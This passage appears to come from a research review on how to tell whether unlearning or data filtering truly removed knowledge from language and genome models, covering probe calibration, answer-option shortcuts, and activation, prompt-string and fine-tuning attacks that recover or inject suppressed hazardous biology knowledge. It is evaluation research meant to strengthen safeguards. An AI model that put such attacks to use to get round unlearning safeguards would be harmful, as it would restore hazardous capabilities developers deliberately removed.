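| Threshold | Never-exposed models at or above it | Exposed models below it | Highest plausible miss rate at 95% confidence |
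|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 10% |
| 60% | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 24% |
| 65% | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 57% |

The middle threshold misclassifies the fewest models, six out of 60. The highest one never flags a model that wasn't exposed to the data, which is what a regulator would want before fining a company for failing to delete data. But a score below 65% is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because 12 of the 30 models that had it also scored below 65%. Such a score is only two and a half times as common among the never-exposed models as among those 30.

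A score below 55% is better evidence that the knowledge is absent, even though the probe falsely flags 12 controls at that threshold. In this sample, 60% of never-exposed models score that low, compared with at most about 10% of exposed ones, so the result is about six times as common when the knowledge is absent. A claim of absence therefore needs the probe's detection rate as well as its false-alarm rate. Many models without the knowledge will still fail at this threshold, and their developers will need another way to clear them.

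Evaluators should fix the threshold before they test the unlearned model. They should also measure both error rates on models they did not use to choose it, because a threshold chosen on 60 models will usually perform a little better on those models than on others.

The harder problem is that exposed models are too easy to detect, because nobody has tried to hide their knowledge. The evaluator needs to know how often the probe detects knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, and a probe that detects 30 of 30 exposed models might detect far fewer models with suppressed knowledge. In the "historical fiction" example, the logit lens separated exposed from never-exposed models well but gave the wrong result for a model that had gone through unlearning.

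### What a label-trained probe would have to pass

Researchers would have to test a calibrated probe on models with suppressed knowledge to show that it can support a claim of absence. They usually cannot be sure that an unlearned model still has the knowledge, but the evidence is nearly conclusive for the circuit-broken models in *Deep Ignorance*, whose scores recovered after training on Wikipedia articles that did not detectably raise the filtered models' scores. A researcher could fit the same probe, with the same labelled statements, to the unfiltered, filtered and circuit-broken models, all of which are public.

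If the probe scored the circuit-broken models about as high as the unfiltered one and the filtered models near the floor, a low score on another unlearned model would be evidence that the knowledge was gone. That evidence would be stronger if the result also held for suppression methods the researcher had not used to design the probe, and for single facts as well as averages over a thousand statements. If the circuit-broken models scored like the filtered ones, a low score would not be evidence that the knowledge was absent, even if the probe rarely raised false alarms.

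The filtered models might also score high, as the genome model Evo 2 did when researchers probed it on viruses its developers had withheld from training. Running the probe on an untrained network would help show whether the high scores came from something the filtered models had inferred or from what the probe had learned from its labels.

This experiment can't estimate the error rate precisely, though. With only five filtered models, even a perfect result would leave a false-alarm rate of up to 45% plausible, and the models share an architecture and much of their data. Fine-tuned controls like *OpenUnlearning*'s take little enough compute that researchers could make hundreds, which would lower that upper limit to 1%. But researchers would first have to show that the probe's error rates are similar on planted and pretrained knowledge.

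## What questions and attacks seem to recover from models that never knew

Tests that use only a model's answers give false alarms too. A model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject, and an attack meant to bring out hidden knowledge can make the model better at this.

### Answering without the question

Choosing the longest option answers 46% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, against 25% by chance, probably because question writers add qualifications to the right answer until it is strictly true and leave the wrong ones short. O'Brien and colleagues gave three large language models the four options without the question, and all three did better than the longest-option rule. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly end in December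 2023 and the benchmark came out in March 2024.

One question is about what a certain enzyme does when influenza A viruses replicate. The right option is the longest, so a model can choose it for its length. But it is also the only option that describes the influenza genome, so a model that has learned some virology could choose it for that reason. A model that chooses the right option without seeing the question may therefore still be using knowledge.

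The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. If the models' successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so they must have relied largely on the same cues.

This correction is incomplete. With the 405 subtracted from each model's total, Llama 3.3 still got 291 of the remaining 868 right without the question (33.5%), and the other two got 28.7% and 26.8%. The filtered models, which saw the questions, scored 34% to 35%. Llama 3.3 is about ten times their size and may be better at guessing, but its result shows that a model can score in the mid-thirties without reading the question. Giving the filtered models only the options would show how much of their margin over chance comes from guessing.

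Removing questions also has a cost, as the scores on each part of the test show:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The figures for the 868 questions differ by less than a point from those O'Brien and colleagues report elsewhere. The unfiltered model beats the strong-filter model by 24 points on the removed questions but by only 8.5 on the others. Withholding biology papers should not have made that much difference if the shortcuts depended only on length. The removed questions probably tested some biology too, so the corrected set has a lower floor but is also less useful for distinguishing the two models.

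The cloze version blocks most shortcuts by never showing the model the options together. The researchers started again from all 1,273 questions and used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 that don't work in this form, such as questions with "Both A and C" as an option. The other 1,076 include many of the questions that models could answer from the options when they saw them side by side.

This is probably the main reason the strong-filter model scores 11 points lower on cloze than on multiple choice. Cloze is also harder for a model that knows the subject, and the unfiltered model loses almost seven points. Cloze still separates the two models better, by 11.9 points compared with 7.6 on multiple choice.

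### A false alarm from disturbed activations

One attack in *Deep Ignorance* raised the filtered models' scores on multiple choice but not on cloze. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 practice questions to optimise changes to the activations at five layers, over 64 steps, so that a model would answer correctly. They then applied these changes while the model answered the test questions. They call the attack "surprisingly effective" on multiple choice, and speculate that the model had learned general heuristics for answering such questions.

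The guess is plausible, since 32 practice questions can hardly contain the answers to 868 others. The attack might instead have recovered some biology knowledge that slipped through the filter, but then the cloze scores should have risen too, although cloze can miss weak knowledge. Most likely, the attack produced a false alarm by raising the scores of models that contained very little biology knowledge to recover.

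An evaluator who ran the attack only on an unlearned model might have reported the whole rise in score as suppressed knowledge. Knowing the controls' pre-attack scores would not help, because the attack raises those scores too.

Fine-tuning can cause similar false alarms, as when papers with false biology raised the filtered models' scores.

### When the attack supplies the answer

Some attacks may teach a model the knowledge they seem to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this makes many reports of failed unlearning hard to trust.

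Feng and colleagues' clearest experiment uses Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU's invented authors existed. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 authors, then trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the test questions improved significantly, although it could not have known anything about the authors beforehand.

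The researchers conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from one author to another. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. They say the training and test questions concern different people, which requires splitting the questions by author. Whatever the mechanism, training a model on some TOFU questions can raise its score on the rest even if the model has no suppressed knowledge of them.

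Some recoveries are evidence of retained knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio after unlearning hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five harmless examples could hardly teach that much biology, and 62.4% is well above what the three large models scored from the answer options alone, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

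Prompts can carry information too. The Enhanced GCG attack searches for a 100-token string that brings out unlearned answers when placed before any question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 15 bits, so the string can carry up to about 1,500 bits. Picking one of four options takes two bits, so recording the right answers to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. Feng and colleagues point out that the string has room for all the answers the attack appeared to recover.

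The string in that attack had room for the answers, but the researchers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which left little opportunity to encode hundreds of answers in it.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt could transfer knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a string on that copy. Placing the string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge.

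The result is weaker evidence than the Phi-1.5 experiment, because nobody had kept biology out of Llama 3.2's training data. The string may have brought out knowledge the model already had. It may also have made the model better at using the answer options, since 53.8% is about what much larger models scored without seeing the questions. Repeating the experiment on a filtered model would largely rule out existing knowledge, and a cloze test would help show whether the string had taught facts or only how to choose among the options.

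The answer format also changed the results on an unlearned model. With the attack string, the model scored 53.9% when the researchers took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked the answer it wrote out. A model would almost never write out a correct answer by luck, so the 26.3% could reflect some knowledge. But the attack had hardly improved the written answers, much as disturbing the activations left the filtered models' cloze scores low.

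The format of the fine-tuning data can also hide knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned from full texts, on each kind of material. The models tended to need fewer examples to recover when the format matched the one used for unlearning. So a fine-tuning attack may fail because the evaluator used the wrong format.

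Feng and colleagues propose two principles for future evaluations. *Minimal information injection* means adding as little new information to the model as possible, and *downstream task awareness* means testing the model in the ways people will use it, including open-ended writing. They recommend that researchers set and disclose a budget for injected information and report results in several formats. They also suggest checking whether a short prompt can make the model reproduce a longer passage from its training data. If it can, the passage is very probably stored in the weights, because the prompt is too short to contain it. A model that fails this check may still know the facts.

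The first principle is harder to apply to open-weight models, because real attackers can fine-tune them on dangerous papers. Evaluators can keep this strong attack if they also run it on a model that never saw the data, to measure how much a model learns from the attack itself.

### Correcting for what re-exposure teaches

*OpenUnlearning* makes this correction for fine-tuning. Its researchers train the unlearned model on the forget set again, for one pass through the 400 questions about the 20 missing authors, and do the same with a retrained model. They then compute

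relearning ratio = (retrained model's gain) / (unlearned model's gain)

and reduce any result above 1 to 1. Suppose the retrained model's score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the unlearned model's from 0.30 to 0.70. The gains are 0.2 and 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5. Half of the unlearned model's gain is what the same training gives a model that had never seen the authors. The other half suggests that the unlearned model still had some knowledge to build on.

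The researchers use this ratio to judge the tests themselves, by checking whether the models that a test passed as unlearned improve faster than the retrained model. ROUGE, the word-overlap score, gets 0.48 on this measure. The truth ratio gets only 0.43, although it was the best of the 12 tests at separating exposed from never-exposed models. A test can therefore be good at telling those two groups apart and still pass many models that relearn faster than the retrained one.

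The ratio depends only on gains, so it can mislead when the two models start from different scores. If unlearning had lowered the model's score to 0.05 and re-exposure had raised it to 0.45, the gain would again be 0.4 and the ratio 0.5. But the model would end below the retrained model's 0.50, and part of its gain might only have repaired damage from the unlearning. Evaluators should also compare the final scores.

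*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) applies the same idea to image generators, but inverts the fraction and doesn't cap it. Mandal and Gottwald fine-tuned each model on 20 images from the forgotten class for 50 steps, then measured how much more often it generated that class. Four models that had unlearned male faces regained between 1.33 and 1.53 times as much as a retrained model gained, which they interpret as a sign that the data were still encoded. Six models that had unlearned the handwritten digit 1 regained between 0 and 0.32 times as much, which they interpret as successful unlearning.

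The second interpretation is less secure. The model that regained nothing had undergone the crudest method, which simply made it worse at the forgotten images. It was already producing unrecognisable pictures before the attack, and a broken generator will not relearn much in 50 steps, whatever it still stores. The others regained less than a third as much as a model that had never seen the digit, so something other than missing knowledge was probably slowing their relearning. *OpenUnlearning*'s cap would hide this problem by giving all six a perfect score of 1. Mandal and Gottwald ran each attack only once and judged it from 128 generated images, so the exact values are uncertain.

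### Scores below the floor

A model can also show less knowledge than one that never saw the data. *OpenUnlearning* ranks eight unlearning methods by a forgetting score, which is the harmonic mean of four test scores after each is subtracted from 1. Higher scores mean less knowledge. The exposed model scores 0.00 and the retrained model scores 0.31.

The retrained model's score is far from 1 partly because one of the tests counts how many tokens of the correct answer a model predicts, and a model can predict many of them from the question's wording and ordinary grammar alone.

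GradDiff, which makes the forget set's answers less probable while continuing to train on the retain set, scores 0.97. Ignorance can't explain a score so far from 0.31. Either the model has learned to avoid the answers, which points to suppression, or unlearning has damaged it. The model kept 79% of the original's general usefulness, so there was some damage, but not a collapse. *OpenUnlearning* calls the result over-unlearning. It also measures how closely each model resembles the retrained one under membership-inference attacks, where 1 is a match. GradDiff scores 0.003 on this measure, while SimNPO, a method with a forgetting score of 0.32, scores 0.63.

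Without the retrained model for comparison, GradDiff would look like the best method. It scores highest, at 0.87, when the researchers combine only forgetting and usefulness. The same formula would give the retrained model 0.47, lower than six of the eight methods.

Some models that learned biology during pretraining also score below the floor. EleutherAI, the research group that released the *Deep Ignorance* models, lists results for filtering and circuit-breaking, separately and together, in its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model card. Some models also had latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

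| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Unfiltered, circuit-breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Unfiltered, circuit-breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter, circuit-breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% |

On multiple choice, the unfiltered model with circuit-breaking scores about six points below the strong-filter model. Adding latent adversarial training lowers its cloze score to exactly that of the strong-filter model, so an evaluator with only the cloze results could not tell the two apart. The multiple-choice score is more informative, because 27.42% is eight points lower than expected from a model that never learned the subject.

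The bottom row shows why a low score isn't proof of hidden knowledge. Circuit-breaking also lowered the strong-filter model's score by ten points, although that model had little hazardous knowledge to suppress. It presumably stopped the model from using general biology or test-taking tricks on these questions. A score below the floor therefore shows that something is interfering with the model's answers, but not whether the model has the knowledge.

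Further training on harmless text, like the Wikipedia articles O'Brien and colleagues used, can help settle this. If the interference suppressed only ordinary guessing ability, the score should return to the floor and stop there. If the score rises well past the floor, the model had probably kept some of the knowledge.

### A guide to reading scores

In this guide, the floor is the range of scores that several controls get after undergoing the same attack as the tested model. The exposed model should score well above this range.

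| Tested model's score | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Above the floor | Knowledge remains, or the model is better than the controls at the answer format | Repeat the test without listed options; compare gains and final scores after identical fine-tuning |
| At the floor | Knowledge is absent, or suppression happens to produce the same score | Try another format; train on harmless text and see whether the score rises |
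| Below the floor | Suppression, damage, or interference with ordinary guessing | Train on harmless text and see whether the score stops at the floor or passes it |

A score that matches the retrained model's is weaker evidence that knowledge is absent if the developer could choose when to stop unlearning. A method that moves a model from 0 to 0.97 on *OpenUnlearning*'s forgetting scale will usually pass close to 0.31, the retrained model's score, on the way. If the developer stops there, the scores will match even if the method has only made the answers less probable.

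## Whether a model can work out what was withheld

When never-exposed models beat chance on a sound test, they must have some knowledge of the subject. Fragments of the target text, such as quotations or translations, may have passed through the filter, which is residual exposure. The models may also have reconstructed the knowledge, either by inferring answers from documents that each contain only a hint or by learning a neighbouring subject whose rules also apply to this one. Chen and colleagues' filtered model kept about two-thirds of its above-chance score on hazard questions, and any of these routes could explain part of what remained.

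How a model learned withheld information determines what a developer can do about it. A better filter can catch leftover fragments, but it can't stop inference or transfer, because in those cases the model learns from text the developer meant to keep.

| Route | What stayed in the training data | Expected pattern in the answers | Deciding experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover fragments | Copies, quotations or translations that the filter missed | Good on the items that the fragments cover, poor on the rest | Remove the fragments and retrain |
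| Inference from scattered hints | Documents that together imply the answer, though none states it | The answer follows the hints, even when they mislead | Change the hints so that they imply something else, and retrain |
| Transfer from a neighbouring field | A subject that follows similar rules | Better on what resembles the neighbour, worse with distance from it | Withhold the neighbouring field too, and retrain |

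### How GPT-2 picked up some French

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers deliberately removed pages that were not in English. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues nevertheless tested whether the model could translate between English and French. Their prompts contained example sentence pairs, followed by a new sentence to translate.

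BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English, which beat several systems designed to learn translation without translated examples, though the best of those reached 33.5. It scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically inferred word list.

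These scores surprised the researchers, so they ran a language detector over the training data. It found 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. That was about 500 times less than the French collections used in earlier work on translation without examples, but still roughly 1.7 million words, or perhaps 20 novels. Some of the French came with a translation. One page quoted a Canadian politician's post in French and then explained it in English, and another remarked that "perfume" sounds better as "parfum".

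The leftover fragments of French are the obvious explanation for GPT-2's ability to translate. The model also scored higher translating into English than into French, which suggests that transfer helped as well. Radford and colleagues credit the higher score to GPT-2's strong command of English, which would let it build a plausible English sentence around a few French words it recognised. Many French words also look like English ones, and the example pairs in the prompt taught the model a little more. The researchers did not retrain GPT-2 without the 10 megabytes of French, which would have shown how much of the 11.5 BLEU came from that text.

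### Removing the fragments

GPT-2's training data were not unusual in containing other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that supposedly English collections contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens. These made up less than 1% of the text, and one collection had already been filtered by a classifier meant to exclude other languages.

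Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested English models on about 50 languages. For the model RoBERTa, success at identifying parts of speech depended more on how much of a language had leaked into its training data than on the language's similarity to English. For RoBERTa's two sizes, success had rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 with the amount of leaked text, and 0.26 and 0.30 with similarity. This pattern fits learning from leaked fragments better than transfer from English. For an older model, BERT, the two factors mattered about equally, which leaves the question open. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining on text that is verifiably all English, but they doubt that anyone could produce enough of it.

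Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), at Google, ran a narrower version of that experiment in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations. Its training data turned out to contain more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, covering English and 44 other languages. They then trained smaller versions without the pairs they had detected. At one billion parameters, translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian fell by an average of 7.4 BLEU, or by 5.9 when the prompt contained five examples. At eight billion parameters, the loss was about 2 to 3 BLEU in several conditions.

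So the small model learned a good deal from the fragments, but the larger one depended on them less. The larger model may have learned from shorter fragments, which the detector would have missed because it could find only whole translated sentences. Or it may have inferred how the languages correspond from separate texts in each.

In a later experiment, *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) removed more, taking out every document that contained two languages. This lowered the average score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations, which made up 10–17% of the bilingual text, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only those that switched between languages without translating, which made up 72%, raised it to 12.4. The amount of text a filter misses is therefore a poor guide to how well it worked, because a small share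 of the right kind of document can undo most of its effect.

The remaining 9.8 BLEU also understates what the models could do, because part of the low score came from failing to answer in the right language. On translation from English to German, models trained without the translated documents wrote German only about 45% of the time, compared with 85% for models trained with them. When they did write German, they scored 18.5, compared with 25.1 for the models trained with those documents.

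*Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that models trained without parallel texts translated a word correctly more often if their training data happened to contain bilingual signals for it. We would expect this if the models learned from fragments, but such words are probably also more common and so easier to learn. The same study found that a model trained on translations at the start lost its ability to translate between English and Chinese once the translations ran out. A fragment seen early in training may therefore leave no visible ability at the end, though the weights may still hold some trace of it.

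The PaLM result seems to conflict with the filtering studies, in which withholding a subject made more difference as models grew. This may be because Maiwald and colleagues removed the viral proteins themselves, whereas the PaLM researchers kept plenty of text in both languages and removed only the sentences that linked them. A larger model could then reconstruct the missing links from what remained. If so, filters will work less well when they remove only the connection between two things that the model still learns about. Two results from such different fields are weak evidence for a general rule, but inference experiments have tested this kind of missing connection.

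### Naming a city from its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no training document states. A developer might, for example, delete every mention of a dangerous fact but keep ordinary laboratory protocols that imply it. The researchers used harmless puzzles so they could control exactly what the documents contained.

In one puzzle, the researchers gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, most of which gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a nearby town could not reveal the answer. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances so that they would not match figures the model had memorised.

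One document says that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, which puts it somewhere on an enormous circle around Santiago. Identifying the city as Paris requires combining many such circles.

The researchers made ten fine-tuned models, each with different code names. When asked to name a coded city, the models were right 56% of the time on average. The researchers also asked for a common food there, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. None of the training documents mentioned food, so the models had to combine what they had inferred about the city with what they already knew about its country.

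The models might have named Paris often simply because it is famous, so Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about the other codes. They consistently gave the correct answer more often than this baseline. On multiple-choice questions, even models without fine-tuning tended to pick whichever country lay in the middle of the others, so the researchers had to choose wrong options that did not surround the right one.

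Putting the documents into the prompt worked much worse than training on them. With up to 200 documents in the prompt and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baselines on the city questions. So if a model fails when given the retained documents in a prompt, an evaluator still can't rule out that it could infer the withheld information by training on them.

### Where inference fails

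The fine-tuned models answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. GPT-3.5 strongly favored well-known cities, so the researchers chose famous ones for the main experiment. That experiment's 56% success rate therefore applies only to answers the model was already likely to give, and a withheld laboratory protocol is probably not such an answer.

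The puzzle was also easier than reconstructing a protocol because the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to work out which city the code name stood for. A filtered model might lack the concept it needs to infer, as if it had never read about Paris. The documents also made the inference easier, because thousands of them used the same code name with few distractions, whereas hints in pretraining data are scattered among unrelated documents and may describe the same thing in different words.

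Results on the other four puzzles were mixed:

- In a puzzle about mathematical functions, models saw inputs and outputs and had to state the rule. They managed this for most of the simple rules, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complex ones. When they had to apply one function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%.
- A harder version mixed two functions without naming either. Models identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still did poorly.
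- In a logic puzzle, models inferred whether hidden variables were 0 or 1 from the sums of several variables. They gave the right value an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing.
- In the last puzzle, models saw single flips of a coin that landed on one side either 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing the two reliably takes at least 122 flips. All the models preferred 80% when asked, whichever coin they had trained on.

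The coin puzzle also shows that comparing models can reveal knowledge that can't be detected from one model's answer. Every model preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. By comparing the probabilities the models gave to 80%, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles the researchers gave both models, which suggests that larger models infer more. But the two may differ in more than size, and OpenAI did not disclose how its fine-tuning service worked. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer anything as complex as safety-relevant knowledge in this way.

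Later experiments extend the finding mostly to what models infer about their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that had learned to choose risky options and could then report that they themselves were risky, though no training example had said so. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it behave more generally as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training documents to explain examples they see later.

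These results show that narrow evidence can change a model broadly. They are weaker evidence that a model could infer a withheld protocol, because a protocol may be useless if one quantity is wrong, while a general tendency such as taking risks has few details to get wrong.

Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step. A model that reasons at length before answering might recall the hints separately and combine them only when asked. A probe on its activations before it started reasoning could then correctly find no stored answer, even though the model later produced one.

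A researcher could change the hints to test whether a model inferred the withheld fact or learned it from leaked fragments. If the distances for City 50337 were those of Tokyo, a model relying on them should answer Tokyo, while a model that had seen a leaked document identifying the code as Paris might still answer Paris. For a real filtered model, this would mean editing the retained documents and retraining, which is practical only for small models.

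### A genome model that still predicts virulence

The most disputed case of possible reconstruction is Evo 2, which predicts the letters of DNA sequences much as a language model predicts words. Its developers withheld the viruses of animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues tested how much the seven-billion-parameter version could still do with such viruses.

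First, they trained Evo 2 further on some viruses and tested it on relatives they had held back. When the held-back virus was another species of the same genus, the model soon predicted its sequence as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. Far less carried over between genera of the same family. In one family, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence, fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In another family, it did not fall significantly even after longer training.

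The benefit shrinks as evolutionary distance grows, as expected from transfer. The researchers tried only two cases at each distance, which is too few to show exactly where transfer stops.

They also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect viruses by comparing its rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Rankings based on the probabilities Evo 2 gave to the sequences had an average correlation of 0.034. Earlier work had taken such low scores as evidence that the model knew little about human viruses. Further training on viruses raised the correlation to 0.164, but a linear probe on the original model's activations reached 0.159.

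For virulence, the researchers used measurements of how deadly influenza A strains are in mice. Predictions from a probe on the original Evo 2 had a correlation of up to 0.46 with these measurements.

As a control, they ran the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained on text rather than genomes. Evo 2's result was 52.8% better for mutations and 77% better for virulence. These percentages imply the following scores for the text model:

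| Prediction | Evo 2 | Evo 2's lead | Implied score of the text model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | 0.159 | 52.8% | 0.159 / 1.528 ≈ 0.10 | about 0.05 |
| Virulence | 0.46 | 77% | 0.46 / 1.77 ≈ 0.26 | 0.20 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during pretraining despite the filter. They add that the correlations are modest and do not directly indicate a real-world threat.

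### Hidden knowledge or labels

The text model's scores are a rough floor, because it presumably knows almost nothing about viral genomes. But it also lacks nearly everything Evo 2 learned about the genomes of bacteria, plants and animals. The gap between the two models' scores therefore measures the benefit of training on genomes in general, and can't show that Evo 2 knows anything specific about the withheld viruses.

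As far as its developers could ensure, Evo 2 never saw the withheld data. The relevant floors for testing a similar genome model that has unlearned viruses are therefore closer to 0.16 and 0.46 than to 0.10 and 0.26.

Wei and colleagues also compare the mutation score of the probe on Evo 2 with that of ESM 2, a protein model whose training data included the viruses. The two scores were similar, but ESM 2's came from its own probabilities, without a probe. The probe on Evo 2 had trained on 5,600 labelled mutations, and every test mutation came from one of the 14 experiments that had supplied those labels. The result shows that a filtered model with labels can match an unfiltered one without them, but a fair comparison would use a probe on both models.

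Labels may matter even more in the virulence test, although the probe had only 37 strains to learn from. It had far more activations than strains, so it could fit the 37 virulence measurements almost regardless of what the activations represented. In effect, it predicts a new strain's virulence from the labelled strains with the most similar activations. If related strains tend to be about equally deadly, the probe can work as long as Evo 2 represents how similar two sequences are, which it could have learned to do from any genomes.

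The researchers tested the probe on the other 332 strains, chosen at random apart from some balancing, so close relatives could appear in both the training and test sets. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in virus research generally in *ViroBench*. They tested 66 genome models on identifying viruses and their hosts, splitting the training and test data either by genus or by discovery date. Performance dropped sharply under both splits. Their tasks did not include virulence, but the drop makes a random split a poor test of whether a model generalizes to unfamiliar viruses.

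The 0.20 lead over the text model is also less certain because the strains are related. If all 332 test strains were independent, the standard error of the 0.46 score would be about 0.04. If they carried only as much information as 50 independent strains, it would be about 0.11. The researchers reported the score from each model's best layer, which probably inflates both scores.

Wei and colleagues argue that the knowledge was already in Evo 2 because further training on viruses hardly improved the probes. After training on influenza sequences, the model predicted them much better, but its best virulence correlation rose by only 5%. This small gain is at least as easy to explain without assuming that the model had hidden knowledge of viruses. If the probe were drawing on such knowledge, training the model on a large amount of influenza data should have improved the probe's results more. The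 extra training would make little difference if the probe relied on general sequence features and the labels it was trained on.

*ViroBench* offers some indirect evidence that viral data matter. Ye and colleagues found that the diversity of species in a model's training data mattered more than its size. A small model they trained on diverse data outperformed its much larger original version by 67.5%. On their tasks, other advantages did not easily make up for missing data. They classify the Evo models as trained on no viruses other than phages, which infect bacteria. Phages are a likely source of whatever Evo 2 transferred.

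### Controls for Evo 2

Two controls would help to decide: an Evo 2 with random weights, and an unfiltered twin trained in the same way but with the excluded viruses included. Wei and colleagues tested neither. With invented scores for both, their virulence result could mean quite different things:

| Untrained Evo 2 | Evo 2 | Unfiltered twin | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | The labels and simple properties of the sequences produce nearly the whole score |
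| 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 | Evo 2 learned useful features from other genomes, and exposure to the viruses adds almost nothing |
| 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.70 | Evo 2 learned useful features from other genomes, but the filter kept out a good deal |

The middle case would be the most troubling for filtering, since withholding the viruses would hardly have reduced this ability. Even then, someone would have to supply virulence measurements for the probe, so the result would show more about what a person with such data could do with Evo 2 than about what a person without it could learn from the model.

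Splitting the strains by lineage, so that no close relatives of the test strains appear among the labelled ones, would be a first check that takes much less work than training a twin. If the correlation fell sharply, the 0.46 would mostly reflect relatedness between the strains. If it stayed about the same, transfer would be more plausible.

Neither control would reveal fragments of viral sequence left in the filtered training data, because neither involves examining that data. Animal genomes contain the remnants of ancient retroviruses, so a model can be trained on viral sequences even if its developers exclude every file labelled as a virus. These remnants might help the model with HIV, a retrovirus used in four of the 14 mutation experiments. They are less likely to explain the influenza virulence result, because influenza is not a retrovirus. Researchers could check by searching the training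 data for sequences similar to the test viruses and comparing Evo 2's scores on viruses with and without close matches.

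## Which data to withhold when the target is a capability

Before searching training data for leftover fragments, someone has to decide what should not be there. A deletion request names the files, but a developer who wants a model that cannot help with a weapon has no such list. Yoon and colleagues give the example of bomb-making, where a developer could block only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them.

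To build a filtered control, a developer has to turn "cannot help with a weapon" into a set of documents to leave out. Developers usually replace the capability with a topic, collect labelled examples of that topic, train a classifier on them, and remove the documents that score above a chosen threshold. A mistake at any of these steps produces a control that lacks something other than the target capability.

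### From a capability to a threshold

The topic to withhold is sometimes easy to define. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so Maiwald and colleagues could use those records to withhold viral sequences. Hazardous biology has no such label. A virology filter would remove much vaccine research but leave in the ordinary laboratory skills that someone misusing virology would also need. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to draw this boundary and instead aimed for a low score on the WMDP biology questions.

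Labelled examples tend to come from sources that are easy to label. O'Brien and colleagues' examples were almost all scientific papers, but a lecture or a news story can contain the same knowledge, so they had a language model rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had the larger Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages.

A classifier trained on two sets of examples learns whatever distinguishes them, which may be technical vocabulary or writing style. Chen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned classifier worked as a filter, but that adding Claude with written instructions made the filter useless. They suspect that "harmful" is too nuanced for written instructions.

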